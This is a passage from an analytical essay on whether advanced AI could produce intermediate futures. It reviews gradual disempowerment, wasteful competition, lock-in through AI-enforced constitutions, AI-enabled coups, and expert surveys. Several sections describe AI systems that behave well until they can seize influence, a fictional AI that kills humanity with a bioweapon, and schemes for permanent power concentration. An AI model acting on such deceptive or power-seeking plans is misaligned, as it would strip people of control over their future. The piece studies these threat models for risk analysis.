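A permanent mistake that destroys only part of the future's value would produce an intermediate outcome. Researchers have described several ways advanced AI could lead to one, but many of them were trying to warn about catastrophe, so it is often unclear whether the futures they describe count as intermediate.

### Loss of influence without a sudden takeover

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, wanted to replace the familiar picture of a malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise. His alternative has two parts. In the part he calls "going out with a whimper", AI makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure, but not at reaching other goals. For example, an AI system can try thousands of campaign messages and keep the ones that persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because persuasion is easy to measure. It is harder to measure whether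 voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime.

At first, people would notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the world would become too complicated for people to correct by their own reasoning, and they would hand that work too to systems that pursue measurable targets. Police forces might reduce complaints by hiding their failures. Investors who wanted to do good with their profits might have advisers who convinced them they had done good without helping them do it. Christiano expected people to get richer for a while, and thoughtful observers to disagree about whether things were going well. Countries that tried to slow down would fall behind.

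The other part of the essay, "going out with a bang", is about AI systems that seek influence and, like the deceptive system Grace describes, behave well until they have a chance to gain more of it. That chance might come if a war or cyberattack caused many automated systems to fail at once, leaving people unable to regain control. This would be a catastrophe by most definitions, so only the whimper could be an intermediate outcome.

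In the comments on Christiano's essay, Carl Shulman doubted that the whimper would last and expected one extreme or the other. He argued that if AI systems are fairly well aligned, people will use them to build better-aligned ones and to undo earlier damage, such as social media that maximises clicks. If people no longer have the power to do this, they will go on to lose nearly all control over the future.

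Christiano conceded much of this. He thought an AI takeover would follow the whimper, perhaps within a year or so. He also thought his line about human values surviving as a weak force among the stars had been misleading. He had concentrated on the whimper because it was the last period in which people could still prevent disaster. He made a similar point in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, comparing AI systems to 100 billion employees. Once people have delegated their work to that many employees, the employees are far more powerful and can stop people from taking the work back.

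Shulman's argument is the strongest reason to call the whimper a catastrophe, but it has gaps. Another commenter pointed out that partly aligned systems might pursue the wrong aim when asked to improve alignment, so their help would be useful only if people could check the results. Shulman also described a possible exception in which AI systems take over the United States and China, Japan's robot army stays under human control, and AI-run and human-run states both survive.

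The AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned the bang scenario, arguing that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose from a general breakdown, so they might police one another. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that the systems might keep the peace only because they expected to control most of the universe anyway. People could then live comfortably on what was left. But if the systems did nothing worthwhile with their share, the outcome would be almost as bad as the bang on a scale where value is proportional to the resources put to good use.

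### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower process that could happen without any AI system seeking power. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP and pay for labour about 60%, so businesses need people as both customers and workers. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them.

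If AI systems take over people's work, employers and governments no longer depend on people to do it. People can still vote and choose what to buy, but they have less money to spend and can no longer threaten to strike or refuse to serve. Companies that keep humans in charge lose business to those that don't, and countries face similar pressure. Attempts to help can also shift the problem. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people come to rely on a government that no longer needs their work.

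Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment in each area:

| Area | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People may grow richer, but AI systems control a rising share of resources | People struggle to afford necessities in a rich economy |
| Culture | Human culture flourishes but has little influence | AI systems produce culture that people cannot understand, or that manipulates them |
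| Government | Services improve and elections continue, but citizens have little real say | The state treats people as threats or inconveniences |

Relative disempowerment is a possible intermediate outcome in which people could be healthier, safer and richer than they are today. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

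Kulveit and colleagues count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe even if living standards never fall, because people would have lost the ability to direct resources towards what they value. They also think it could plausibly end in extinction, because humans need land and energy that AI systems could use more productively. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, likewise groups permanent disempowerment with extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds the condition that people must have permanently lost any realistic means of regaining their influence, which excludes a society that lets AI make most decisions but can still change the arrangement.

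The value of such a future would still depend on what the AI systems did with the resources they controlled. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy devoted to calculations that people cannot understand, for goals irrelevant to humans. Such an economy could be worthless, but their argument about competition does not show that it would be.

It is also uncertain whether people would let the process continue. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. He expects political movements, conflict and sudden changes of direction, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive, because people react to what they think AI will do as well as to what it does. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

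Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI systems to advise them, write the laws and carry them out, and automated police could stop protests before they began. Resistance in one country would not remove the pressure from competing countries. But Jedlička's objection gives some reason to expect some societies to keep much more influence than others, which would make a mixed future more likely.

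### Competition that wastes resources

People might solve the technical problem of alignment and still lose most of the future's value to competition. Carlsmith discussed this possibility in a July 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?* He assumes that human workers will eventually be unable to compete with AI, but treats whether human values can compete as a separate question. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, but the parents' values direct it. AI systems could similarly do all the work on behalf of people.

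Competition could cause waste even if every group had good values and no AI were misaligned. In a race to settle space, each group might use up resources to move faster, and in an arms race each might build weapons only because the others do. If such a race consumed 60% of all resources and the groups used the rest ideally, the future would have 40% of its possible value on a linear scale. The best reason to expect something closer to utopia is that every group would prefer to avoid the waste. Carlsmith is optimistic that they could often agree to avoid it, especially if better technology makes promises easier to enforce.

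He is more worried about agents he calls "locusts", which value growth and consumption for their own sake. Christiano had suggested that agents with good values could copy any strategy their rivals used and put the resources they gained to different ends. For example, someone who wants to fill the universe with happiness can gather resources in the same way as someone who wants to fill it with paperclips. But a locust might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A group that wanted to use the galaxy for something else could not copy this without defeating its own purpose. It could not negotiate a slower race either, because the locust does not see burning the galaxy as a loss.

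Carlsmith hesitates to call a universe of locusts worthless, even though it looks like a catastrophe. Competition might remove leisure, pleasure and even consciousness if they turned out to be inefficient, or it might reward strategies that cause great suffering. But locusts would probably have to be highly intelligent and keep solving new problems, and for all anyone knows, every mind that can do this and reflect on itself is conscious. They might also form something like an ecosystem, with many ways of living. Carlsmith suggests that people might feel about this universe as they now feel about nature, which some find bleak and others see as a mixture of good and bad.

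He still thinks unrestrained competition could be so bad that people should not risk it. But preventing it would require firm limits on which agents people could create and how quickly those agents could grow. Whoever enforced these limits would have enormous power, and might impose tyranny or permanent stagnation.

One commenter on Carlsmith's talk estimated that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation, but thought that serious precautions would be necessary if attackers had an advantage in space. The 20% could represent a certain loss of a fifth of the value, which would be an intermediate outcome, or a one-in-five chance of losing everything, which would be much closer to the two-outcome view.

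### Abundance for a few

AI could make the world vastly richer while most of the income goes to the people who own the AI systems. *How to Count AIs* calls where the returns from automating human work will go a hard economic question. Owners could keep most of the gains if a few companies control the best systems, but competition among many companies could lower prices and leave more of the gains to customers.

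As Bostrom argued, even a tiny share of vast wealth could be enough for a very good life. If total income grew a thousandfold and a few owners took 99% of it, everyone else would still share ten times today's total income. This is the strongest reason to call such a future a utopia, at least by today's standards.

The case for calling it a catastrophe starts with the possibility that the owners would stop sharing. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares governments that live on AI revenue to rentier states, which earn most of their income from resources such as oil and so have less reason to look after their citizens. It recommends taxing AI before governments lose the incentive to do so. The paper cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most people in such states live in abject poverty. But citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly prosperous, though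 they have little say in government. Their situation is closer to relative disempowerment, so the comparison supports an intermediate outcome at least as well as a disastrous one.

But AI could make rulers far less dependent on the public than oil does. Oil states still need soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. *Five Worlds of AI* (Aaronson and Barak, 2023) describes a future called AI-Dystopia, in which AI removes this protection, enriches a tiny elite and greatly increases surveillance. It also describes Futurama, a world where AI reduces poverty and does much more good than harm, and remarks that people might disagree about which of the two names fits the same future. A mixed outcome can look like either extreme to someone who considers only the winners or only the losers.

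### Good lives for humans and bad lives for others

A future could also be wonderful for every human and terrible for other minds. Factory farming already benefits people at the expense of animals, and if people owned digital minds, as Moorhouse and MacAskill fear, something similar could happen on a far larger scale. This could happen even if the AI systems were perfectly aligned with their owners' wishes. The owners would benefit, and the victims would have no votes or money to oppose it with.

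How bad this would be depends on how much suffering counts compared with happiness. A future might use 90% of all resources to support excellent lives and 10% to support lives that are as bad as the others are good. If equal amounts of happiness and suffering cancel out, this future has 80% of the maximum value. MacAskill tentatively estimates that suffering should count for between four and ten times as much as happiness. At four times, the future has 50% of the maximum value. At nine times it is no better than extinction, and at ten times it is worse.

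Someone who cares only about humans could call the same future a utopia. Isaac Grosof, a reader of Aaronson and Barak's essay, objected to judging worlds this way and asked instead whether any beings, human or not, had interesting and joyful lives. By that standard, a future in which contented humans lived off the misery of machines could be a disaster.

People may find it hard to tell which kind of world they live in. In Futurama, AI systems do much of the work of human experts, and only "a few fringe thinkers" regard them as sentient. If those thinkers are right and the systems suffer, Futurama could be a moral catastrophe that almost none of its inhabitants notice. Competition might instead favour machines without consciousness because they were cheaper to run, and such machines would not suffer or enjoy anything. Cheap substitutes for meat could end most animal farming even if people's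 values stayed the same, but they would not help wild animals.

### AI that changes the world slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject both utopian and dystopian forecasts about superintelligence. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world profoundly, but over decades. After a method is invented, companies have to turn it into useful products, and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them.

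Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in control of AI systems, with more and more jobs consisting of directing and checking them. As with earlier technologies, some people would gain and others would lose. The risks they list include inequality, mass surveillance and the weakening of democracy. The world could become better than it is today and still have many of the same faults.

In later replies to critics, they stressed that "normal" did not mean trivial or predictable. They also wrote an article with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI becoming superintelligent within a few years. The two groups agreed that a strong form of general AI, if built and deployed in the near future, would not be a normal technology. The slow scenario is therefore limited evidence about the two-outcome view, which concerns what happens if superintelligence arrives.

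The overall probability of an intermediate outcome can be much higher than the probability if superintelligence is built. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence, and that this would always lead to an intermediate outcome. They think the chance of an intermediate outcome is only 5% if somebody does build it. Their overall probability of an intermediate outcome is 43% (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.05), but they still accept something very close to the two-outcome view of superintelligence.

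Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does apply to superintelligence. They distinguish a system's intelligence from its power to affect the world, and think people can limit that power even when a system is very capable. If they are right, one mistake in a system's goals need not decide the whole future. If they are wrong, slow change may only last until someone builds superintelligence. If AI progress instead stops for good, the result could be what Bostrom calls permanent stagnation, which he counts as a catastrophe.

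### Two lists of possible futures

Aaronson and Barak's remaining worlds are AI-Fizzle, Singularia and Paperclipalypse. In AI-Fizzle, progress stops fairly soon, and AI disappoints as nuclear power did. In Singularia, superintelligent AIs treat people as benevolent gods might, giving them unlimited abundance. In Paperclipalypse, superintelligent AIs cause human extinction. Aaronson and Barak chose extreme cases deliberately and gave no probabilities. They allowed that the real future might be a mixture of these worlds or move from one to another.

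Three of the five futures on the list, AI-Fizzle, Futurama and AI-Dystopia, could be intermediate, but none of them contains superintelligence. The other two do, and one is a utopia and the other a catastrophe, so the list keeps the two-outcome view of superintelligence. One reader thought the list needed a sixth world, in which civilisation changes dramatically and quickly but the mixture of good and bad is so complex that people disagree about whether things have improved.

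The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) offers more possibilities of this kind. He describes twelve scenarios for the next ten thousand years:

| Scenario | What happens | Superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploaded minds and AIs live side by side under property rights | Yes |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI runs society under strict rules, and most people approve | Yes |
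| Protector god | An AI helps people discreetly, so that they still feel in control | Yes |
| Gatekeeper | An AI interferes only as much as it must to stop anyone building another superintelligence | Yes |
| Enslaved god | Humans confine an AI and use it to produce technology and wealth | Yes |
| Zookeeper | An AI keeps some humans alive, and they are unhappy | Yes |
| Descendants | AIs replace humans, who regard them as worthy heirs | Yes |
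| Conquerors | An AI gets rid of humanity | Yes |
| Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploaded minds share wealth without private property | No |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state bans research that could lead to superintelligence | No |
| Reversion | People return to a simpler society with little technology | No |
| Self-destruction | Humanity destroys itself before building superintelligence | No |

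Humans survive in six of the eight scenarios that contain superintelligence. A benevolent dictator could end poverty and disease but limit people's freedom. To stay hidden, a protector god would have to allow some preventable suffering. The outcome with an enslaved god would depend on who controlled it and, if it were conscious, on how it experienced its confinement. In the libertarian utopia, humans would own a small part of a world that machines mostly controlled. All of these could be intermediate outcomes.

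Most mediocre or mixed futures could still fall at one extreme or the other, depending on the value scale. If value has a low ceiling, life under a benevolent dictator might be close to the best possible. A gatekeeper that permanently held back technology would cause stagnation, which is a catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

Tegmark's list shows that superintelligence is compatible with many middling futures, but not that any of them is likely. A gatekeeper or a protector god could do almost anything but would choose to do very little. Someone would probably have to design it that way, which would mean solving the alignment problem and then using the solution for a modest goal.

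## Lock-in and whether an intermediate future could last

Even if superintelligence can lead to a mediocre or mixed future, that future might not last. A surviving society has a long time to notice and repair its flaws, and if it never does, some disaster may eventually destroy it. An unfair or unfree world would then be a temporary stage before either near-utopia or extinction.

Arithmetic supports this objection. Suppose that in each century a flawed society has a chance *a* of repairing itself for good and a chance *b* of dying out. The probability that it is still flawed after *n* centuries is (1 − *a* − *b*)ⁿ. If *a* is 2% and *b* is 1%, that probability falls below a half after 23 centuries and to about 5% after 100. In the long run, two-thirds of such societies repair themselves and one-third die out. None stays flawed forever, just as every species in Urban's image eventually falls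 off the balance beam.

But a flawed society might also enter lock-in, a state of values, institutions or power that civilisation is extremely unlikely to leave. If this has a 1% chance of happening each century, half the societies repair themselves, a quarter die out and a quarter stay flawed. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, points out that a society with a fixed yearly chance of entering a stable state should eventually end up in one. The objection therefore depends on whether a society could make its flaws permanent.

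### An AI-enforced constitution

Finnveden and colleagues use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They say much less about how likely people are to build such institutions.

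Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, describes how a country, company or alliance that dominated the world could make a constitution permanent:

1. Train an AI system that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. Give that system authority over all military and police AI, so that nobody can build forces that would disobey the constitution.
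3. Store copies of the system in many places, so that no local disaster can destroy them all.
4. Reload the original version from time to time to check that the working systems, which keep learning, still have their original goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever judges disagree about the US Constitution.

Copying information accurately is the easiest part of lock-in. If three copies of some data each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of an error at a particular point, the chance that most of them are wrong there is about 3 in a million. With five copies, it is about 1 in 100 million. A stored AI system can also preserve much more than a written text can. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about technologies they never knew, but an AI that had discussed a constitution at length with its founders could apply it to cases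 they had not considered.

Finnveden and colleagues discuss four reasons why past governments have not lasted, and argue that future technology or politics could remove each of them:

| Source of change | Past example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years | A world government |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed the ideology of the Soviet Union and communist China | Medicine that stops ageing, or AI systems that never age |
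| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | Technological maturity, when nothing important is left to invent |
| Internal rebellion | Soldiers launch a coup or refuse to stop one | AI systems that share the regime's goals and do the soldiers' work |

Removing only one of these might achieve little. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which suggests that dictators would stay in power only four years longer on average if they did not age.

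A dominant institution could even assign an AI system to watch each person. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses. Watching eight billion people at that price would have cost about $700 trillion a year, around seven times the output of the world economy. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, and a hundredfold fall would cut the cost to about 7% of 2022 output. Finnveden and colleagues also doubt that lock-in would require so much surveillance.

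A group would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that can probably hold power for 10 years uses that time to secure the next 20, then uses those 20 to secure the next 40, and so on. With a 10% risk of losing power every decade, a government has only about a 0.5% chance of lasting 500 years. If the 10% risk instead applies to each of these lengthening periods, it has about a 6% chance of lasting more than a billion years. If the risk also halves from each period to the next, its chance of lasting for ever is about 81%. These rates are illustrative, but they show that a regime could become permanent without ever being perfectly secure.

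Rulers might begin lock-in without any grand plan. If AI greatly speeds up technological and political change, people who only want to keep their positions for a normal lifetime will need much more stable institutions than any that exist today.

Lock-in does not require a dictator. Rival countries could bind themselves to a permanent treaty if each could verify that the other's military AI would obey it. An institution could lock in democratic voting and leave everything else open to change. Values might also become permanent without enforcement, because people will be able to choose the preferences of the AI systems they create, and perhaps those of their children. For example, a generation that saw nothing wrong with owning digital minds could design minds that shared this view.

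People could build such institutions only if they could align AGI with their goals. Otherwise, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI systems to end up in control. But the alignment needed for lock-in is easier to achieve, because systems of roughly human ability would be enough and a dominant institution could ban more capable rivals while it tested its own systems.

### The first division of space

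Many groups could each keep their own values indefinitely if their territory were easier to defend than to attack. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives several reasons this might be true of star systems. An attacker would have to cross enormous distances and hit particular targets from light years away. Defenders could surround themselves with clouds of dust, or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker hoped to capture. If these advantages remained at technological maturity, a group could hold its star systems against a much stronger one. The result would resemble the world of secure communities that Yudkowsky considered in 2001.

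How people first divided space would then matter a great deal. If settlers could keep whatever they reached first, the most powerful groups would own nearly everything. An auction would favour the richest. A carefully chosen rule might be fairer, but the people choosing it could make a mistake that nobody could correct later.

This division could come soon after AI begins to speed up technological progress. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Even within the solar system, according to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, resources that nobody yet owns could supply perhaps a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun. A country or company that seized them could turn a temporary technological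 lead into permanent superiority without fighting.

We can only guess whether defenders would keep their advantage, because that depends on weapons nobody has built. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until new weapons overcame them. Secure borders would also preserve only the division of territory. The owners could still trade star systems or change their minds about how to use them, and if they all came to agree on the best use, it would no longer matter who owned what. A permanently mixed universe would need both secure borders and owners whose aims stayed different.

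### Flaws that nobody repairs

In the discussion of his 2013 essay, Beckstead gave examples of lasting flaws that fall well short of tyranny. In one, an early post-human society divides resources according to how much wealth each person already has. If the people who would use resources well are poorer than the rest, they receive a smaller share, and the future is permanently worse. Suppose they receive 40% of resources instead of the 60% they would have received under a fairer division, and everyone else produces nothing of value. If value is proportional to the resources they receive, the future loses a third of its value.

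Another example is a constitution that unfairly favours certain classes of people and that only a large majority can amend. If an amendment needs 75% of the vote and the favoured classes have 30%, they can block every reform.

Beckstead also mentioned technical standards that are not quite the best but cost too much to replace, such as the US system of weights and measures. He thought each could waste only an extremely small fraction of the future's value, though there might be many.

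Beckstead accepted that people with good values would notice and repair most flaws. But those who could change an unfair constitution may benefit from it or see nothing wrong with it, and more time may not change their minds. He called his examples tentative and had no figures to support them. They also don't show how long such flaws would last without some further mechanism. Over a billion years, a favoured class could lose its votes or its wish to keep its privileges, unless AI enforcement or secure borders prevented this.

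### Control by a small group

People could also gain permanent control by force. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group could use AI to seize power. AI systems loyal to the plotters could replace the soldiers and officials that coups have usually depended on, and could then protect the new rulers from later coups.

Humanity would survive such a takeover, but the future would depend on what the new rulers wanted, as it would under MacAskill and Assadi's immortal dictator. MacAskill thinks such rulers would be more dangerous than an average person with the same power, because people who seek absolute power are more likely to be sadistic or psychopathic. A takeover by a small group could therefore lead to an intermediate outcome or to one worse than extinction.

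A reader of the work on coups thought that attempting one would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust AI systems with the takeover and could not easily use other people to keep those systems under control. The reader also thought that a successful coup would be encouraging in one respect, because AI systems able to take over a country would have handed power to the person who instructed them.

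*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, has two endings, and in one of them people keep control of superintelligence but place it in very few hands. In the "race" ending, an AI waits until there are enough robots to do its work, then kills all humans with a bioweapon and begins to settle space. In the "slowdown" ending, the United States combines its leading AI projects and brings in outside researchers. They switch to a design that preserves the AI systems' chain of thought, a record of their reasoning that people can monitor, which lets them catch misalignment as it appears. The project then builds a superintelligence aligned with senior government officials and the leaders of OpenBrain, the company at the centre of the story, and this small group has power over the fate of humanity.

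Rodriguez and Cox describe the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. Whether the slowdown leads to something like utopia depends on what the people in control decide. If they kept most resources for their own comfort and gave everyone else a pleasant life on Earth, the outcome would be intermediate on most scales.

The scenario gives little evidence about how likely either ending is. Kokotajlo and colleagues reached the first ending by repeatedly asking what would happen next, without aiming for a particular result. The slowdown ending was harder to write because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. A 2026 follow-up, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes what the team thinks should happen instead. In it, the United States and China agree to a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040, and people spend the time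 solving alignment, spreading power widely and keeping the process reversible. The last two measures are also ways of preventing lock-in, so the plan addresses more than extinction.

### Would the effects wash out?

A reader of Beckstead's essay argued that changes to the English language, American politics or Islam will almost certainly not matter in 5,000 years, just as changes to Old Kingdom Egypt do not matter now. But some social arrangements have lasted for thousands of years. Genetic evidence indicates that many Indian groups have married almost entirely within their caste for that long. Even that is a very short time compared with a billion years.

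MacAskill replies that past change does not imply endless change. He gives the example of a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. The example shows that a changing system can come to rest, but not that societies will. He expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how uncertain it is, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover, though he says he is not confident that the events he describes will occur. MacAskill and Assadi think that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. Both estimates are judgements and do not come from a formal model. Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, but in *Weak point in "most important century"*, on his blog Cold Takes, he names lock-in as one of the weakest points in his case and calls his main discussion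 of it "pretty hand-wavy".

The wash-out objection also creates a problem for people who expect either utopia or catastrophe. If everything except extinction washes out, the effects of a tyranny should wash out too. So should the effects of an AI takeover, since an AI that killed everyone would probably build a civilisation of its own. Even human extinction might not leave this part of the universe empty. If most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks there is a better than even chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. He also gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle the region if life on Earth did not. If both chances are 50% and independent, the chance that the region stays empty after human extinction is only 25%.

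Part of the objection is that distant effects are hard to foresee. The same reader asked what anyone could have predicted about the influence of Peter Abelard, a twelfth-century theologian, on modern values. This is a serious problem for people who want to improve the distant future, but an intermediate future could last even if nobody had foreseen or intended it.

### Would an AI's goals stay the same?

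An AI system that enforces a constitution must keep learning about the world, and what it learns could change its goals. New circumstances could also change the meaning of the constitution's terms. For example, a rule that gives every person one vote becomes hard to apply once a digital person can make a thousand copies of itself.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting several copies of the original system and giving them the same evidence in different orders. If the order affects their verdicts, new information may be changing their values in ways the founders would reject. Less-informed versions could also question more-informed ones and report any conclusion that broke a basic rule. If a subject kept causing disagreement, a very cautious institution could forbid its systems to study it, even if that ended progress in philosophy or technology.

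Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could almost eliminate unwanted changes in its own values, but they cannot rule out every possible cause of such changes. They are most confident about stability on Earth for millions of years, because complete stagnation would be enough to achieve it. Over billions or trillions of years, they think alien civilisations are the most likely threat. They also allow that careful reflection might lead institutions with very different starting points to similar conclusions, in which case only institutions that refused to reflect could stay different for ever.

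Some of these methods could make the future worse. A society that stopped technological progress too early would suffer what Bostrom calls permanent stagnation. An institution that relies on AI systems to protect good lives for humans could also be cruel to those systems by repeatedly resetting and testing them, if they have feelings.

### Is every bad lock-in already a catastrophe?

Beckstead's reader allowed one exception to the claim that changes wash out: a tyrannical constitution that unbeatable technology enforces forever. But the reader said this would already count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. Beckstead replied that a permanent flaw counts only if it drastically reduces what humanity can achieve. An unequal division of resources that reduces the future's expected value by a third is not a catastrophe even at the 50% threshold that Greaves considers reasonable.

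Small permanent losses are possible. They may be rare if Cotton-Barratt is right about most permanent mistakes, but nobody has evidence that settles how common they are. A permanent civilisation with 8% of the best future's value would be a catastrophe by Bostrom's standard, but it would still be clearly better than extinction.

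## What researchers expect when offered more than two outcomes

Since 2012, researchers have repeatedly asked AI experts to estimate the probability of intermediate futures, which nobody can measure. They asked each expert to divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". In the surveys that reported averages for all five, experts on average gave most of the probability to the middle three.

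### The survey of 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, give the full results of the survey that Urban cited in his essay. They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and to estimate how good or bad the overall long-run impact on humanity would be. "Extremely bad" meant an existential catastrophe.

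Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people from four groups, and 170 (31%) replied. Their average answers, in per cent, were:

| Group | Replies | Extremely good | On balance good | More or less neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 17 | 24 | 23 | 17 | 18 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 28 | 25 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
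| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 31 | 30 | 20 | 13 | 6 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 20 | 40 | 19 | 13 | 8 |
| **All** | **170** | **24** | **28** | **17** | **13** | **18** |

Without Urban's grouping, respondents on average gave the three middle outcomes a combined probability of 58% and the two extremes 42%. The averages do have a small second peak at "extremely bad", which received 18%, compared with 13% for "on balance bad".

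That second peak comes mainly from attendees of the conferences on artificial general intelligence, who sent 42% of the replies and gave the two extremes a combined probability of 52%. If all four groups counted equally, "on balance bad" and "extremely bad" would each get about 14%, and the second peak would almost disappear. The most-cited authors gave the middle outcomes a combined probability of 72%, with a single peak at "on balance good".

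People who attend a conference on general AI may have thought harder about its effects than other researchers, or they may attend because they already expect those effects to be extreme. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that the first two groups attended, so those respondents knew who was asking. Only 26 of about 250 members of the Greek association replied.

### The AI Impacts surveys

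AI Impacts, a research project that Grace leads, has surveyed much larger groups of people who publish at leading AI conferences. Under its stricter definition, "high-level machine intelligence" exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts asks respondents to assume that such machines will exist at some point and to divide 100% probability among the same five outcomes. The example for "extremely good" is rapid growth in human flourishing, and the example for "extremely bad" is human extinction.

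The 2016 survey had 352 respondents, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) presents its results. In 2023 the project reached 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. Of those who replied, 2,704 answered the question about outcomes, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The answers, in per cent, were:

| Survey | Extremely good | On balance good | More or less neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
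|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, median | 20 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 2023, median | 10 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| 2023, mean | 23 | 29 | 21 | 18 | 9 |

In 2023 the three middle outcomes received 68% on average. The distribution has one peak, at "on balance good", and "extremely bad" received the least.

The medians for 2023 add up to only 75%, because the median answer for each outcome usually comes from a different respondent. The median for "extremely good" is 10% but the mean is 23%, because some respondents gave that outcome a very high probability.

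AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports the same median of 5% for "extremely bad" in the 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents. The mean was 14% and fell to 9% the following year. A separate 2019 survey changed some of the wording and definitions, so its results are only roughly comparable. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives that survey's means as 18% for neutral, 16% for "on balance bad" and 7% for "extremely bad", which leaves 59% for the two good outcomes. In the same survey, 11% of respondents assigned a combined probability of 100% to the good outcomes.

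AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Its report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although AI Impacts' 2023 survey had more respondents. For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, about 10%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The total of 1,580 excludes people AI Impacts had invited by mistake.

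Portfolio's figures come from a different question, which asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The remaining probability, about 82% on average, covers everything from worlds slightly better than disaster to utopia, and Portfolio does not divide it further.

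Answers about extinction or severe disempowerment are not interchangeable with answers about the five outcomes. In 2023, researchers gave extinction or severe disempowerment a mean probability of 16.2%, but gave the "extremely bad" outcome only 9%. Some may have considered disempowerment only "on balance bad". Others may give a disaster more probability when it is the only outcome in the question. But the number of options cannot fully explain the gap, because the two means were much closer in 2022, at 15.7% and 14%.

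Respondents to the fourth survey also said which problems deserved concern over the next thirty years. Portfolio reports that 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, and around 70% about authoritarian control of populations and about growing inequality. Fewer, 46%, were as concerned about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Many of the more common worries are typical of mixed futures. However, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) points out, about the same question in 2023, that a person may be more concerned about one scenario than another because it is worse or because it is more likely.

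### Averages and individuals

An average forecast with two peaks does not show that any one researcher thinks both extremes are possible. Suppose five researchers are certain that the future will be extremely good, and five others are certain that it will be extremely bad. Their average is 50% for each extreme and nothing in between. The average would be the same if all ten held the two-outcome view and gave 50% to each extreme.

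Even when the average probabilities are equal across outcomes, some people may expect only the extremes. Suppose four people in ten split their probability equally between "extremely good" and "extremely bad", while the other six split theirs equally among the three middle outcomes. Each of the five outcomes then averages 20%.

Individual answers are therefore more informative than averages. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives several results of this kind for 2023:

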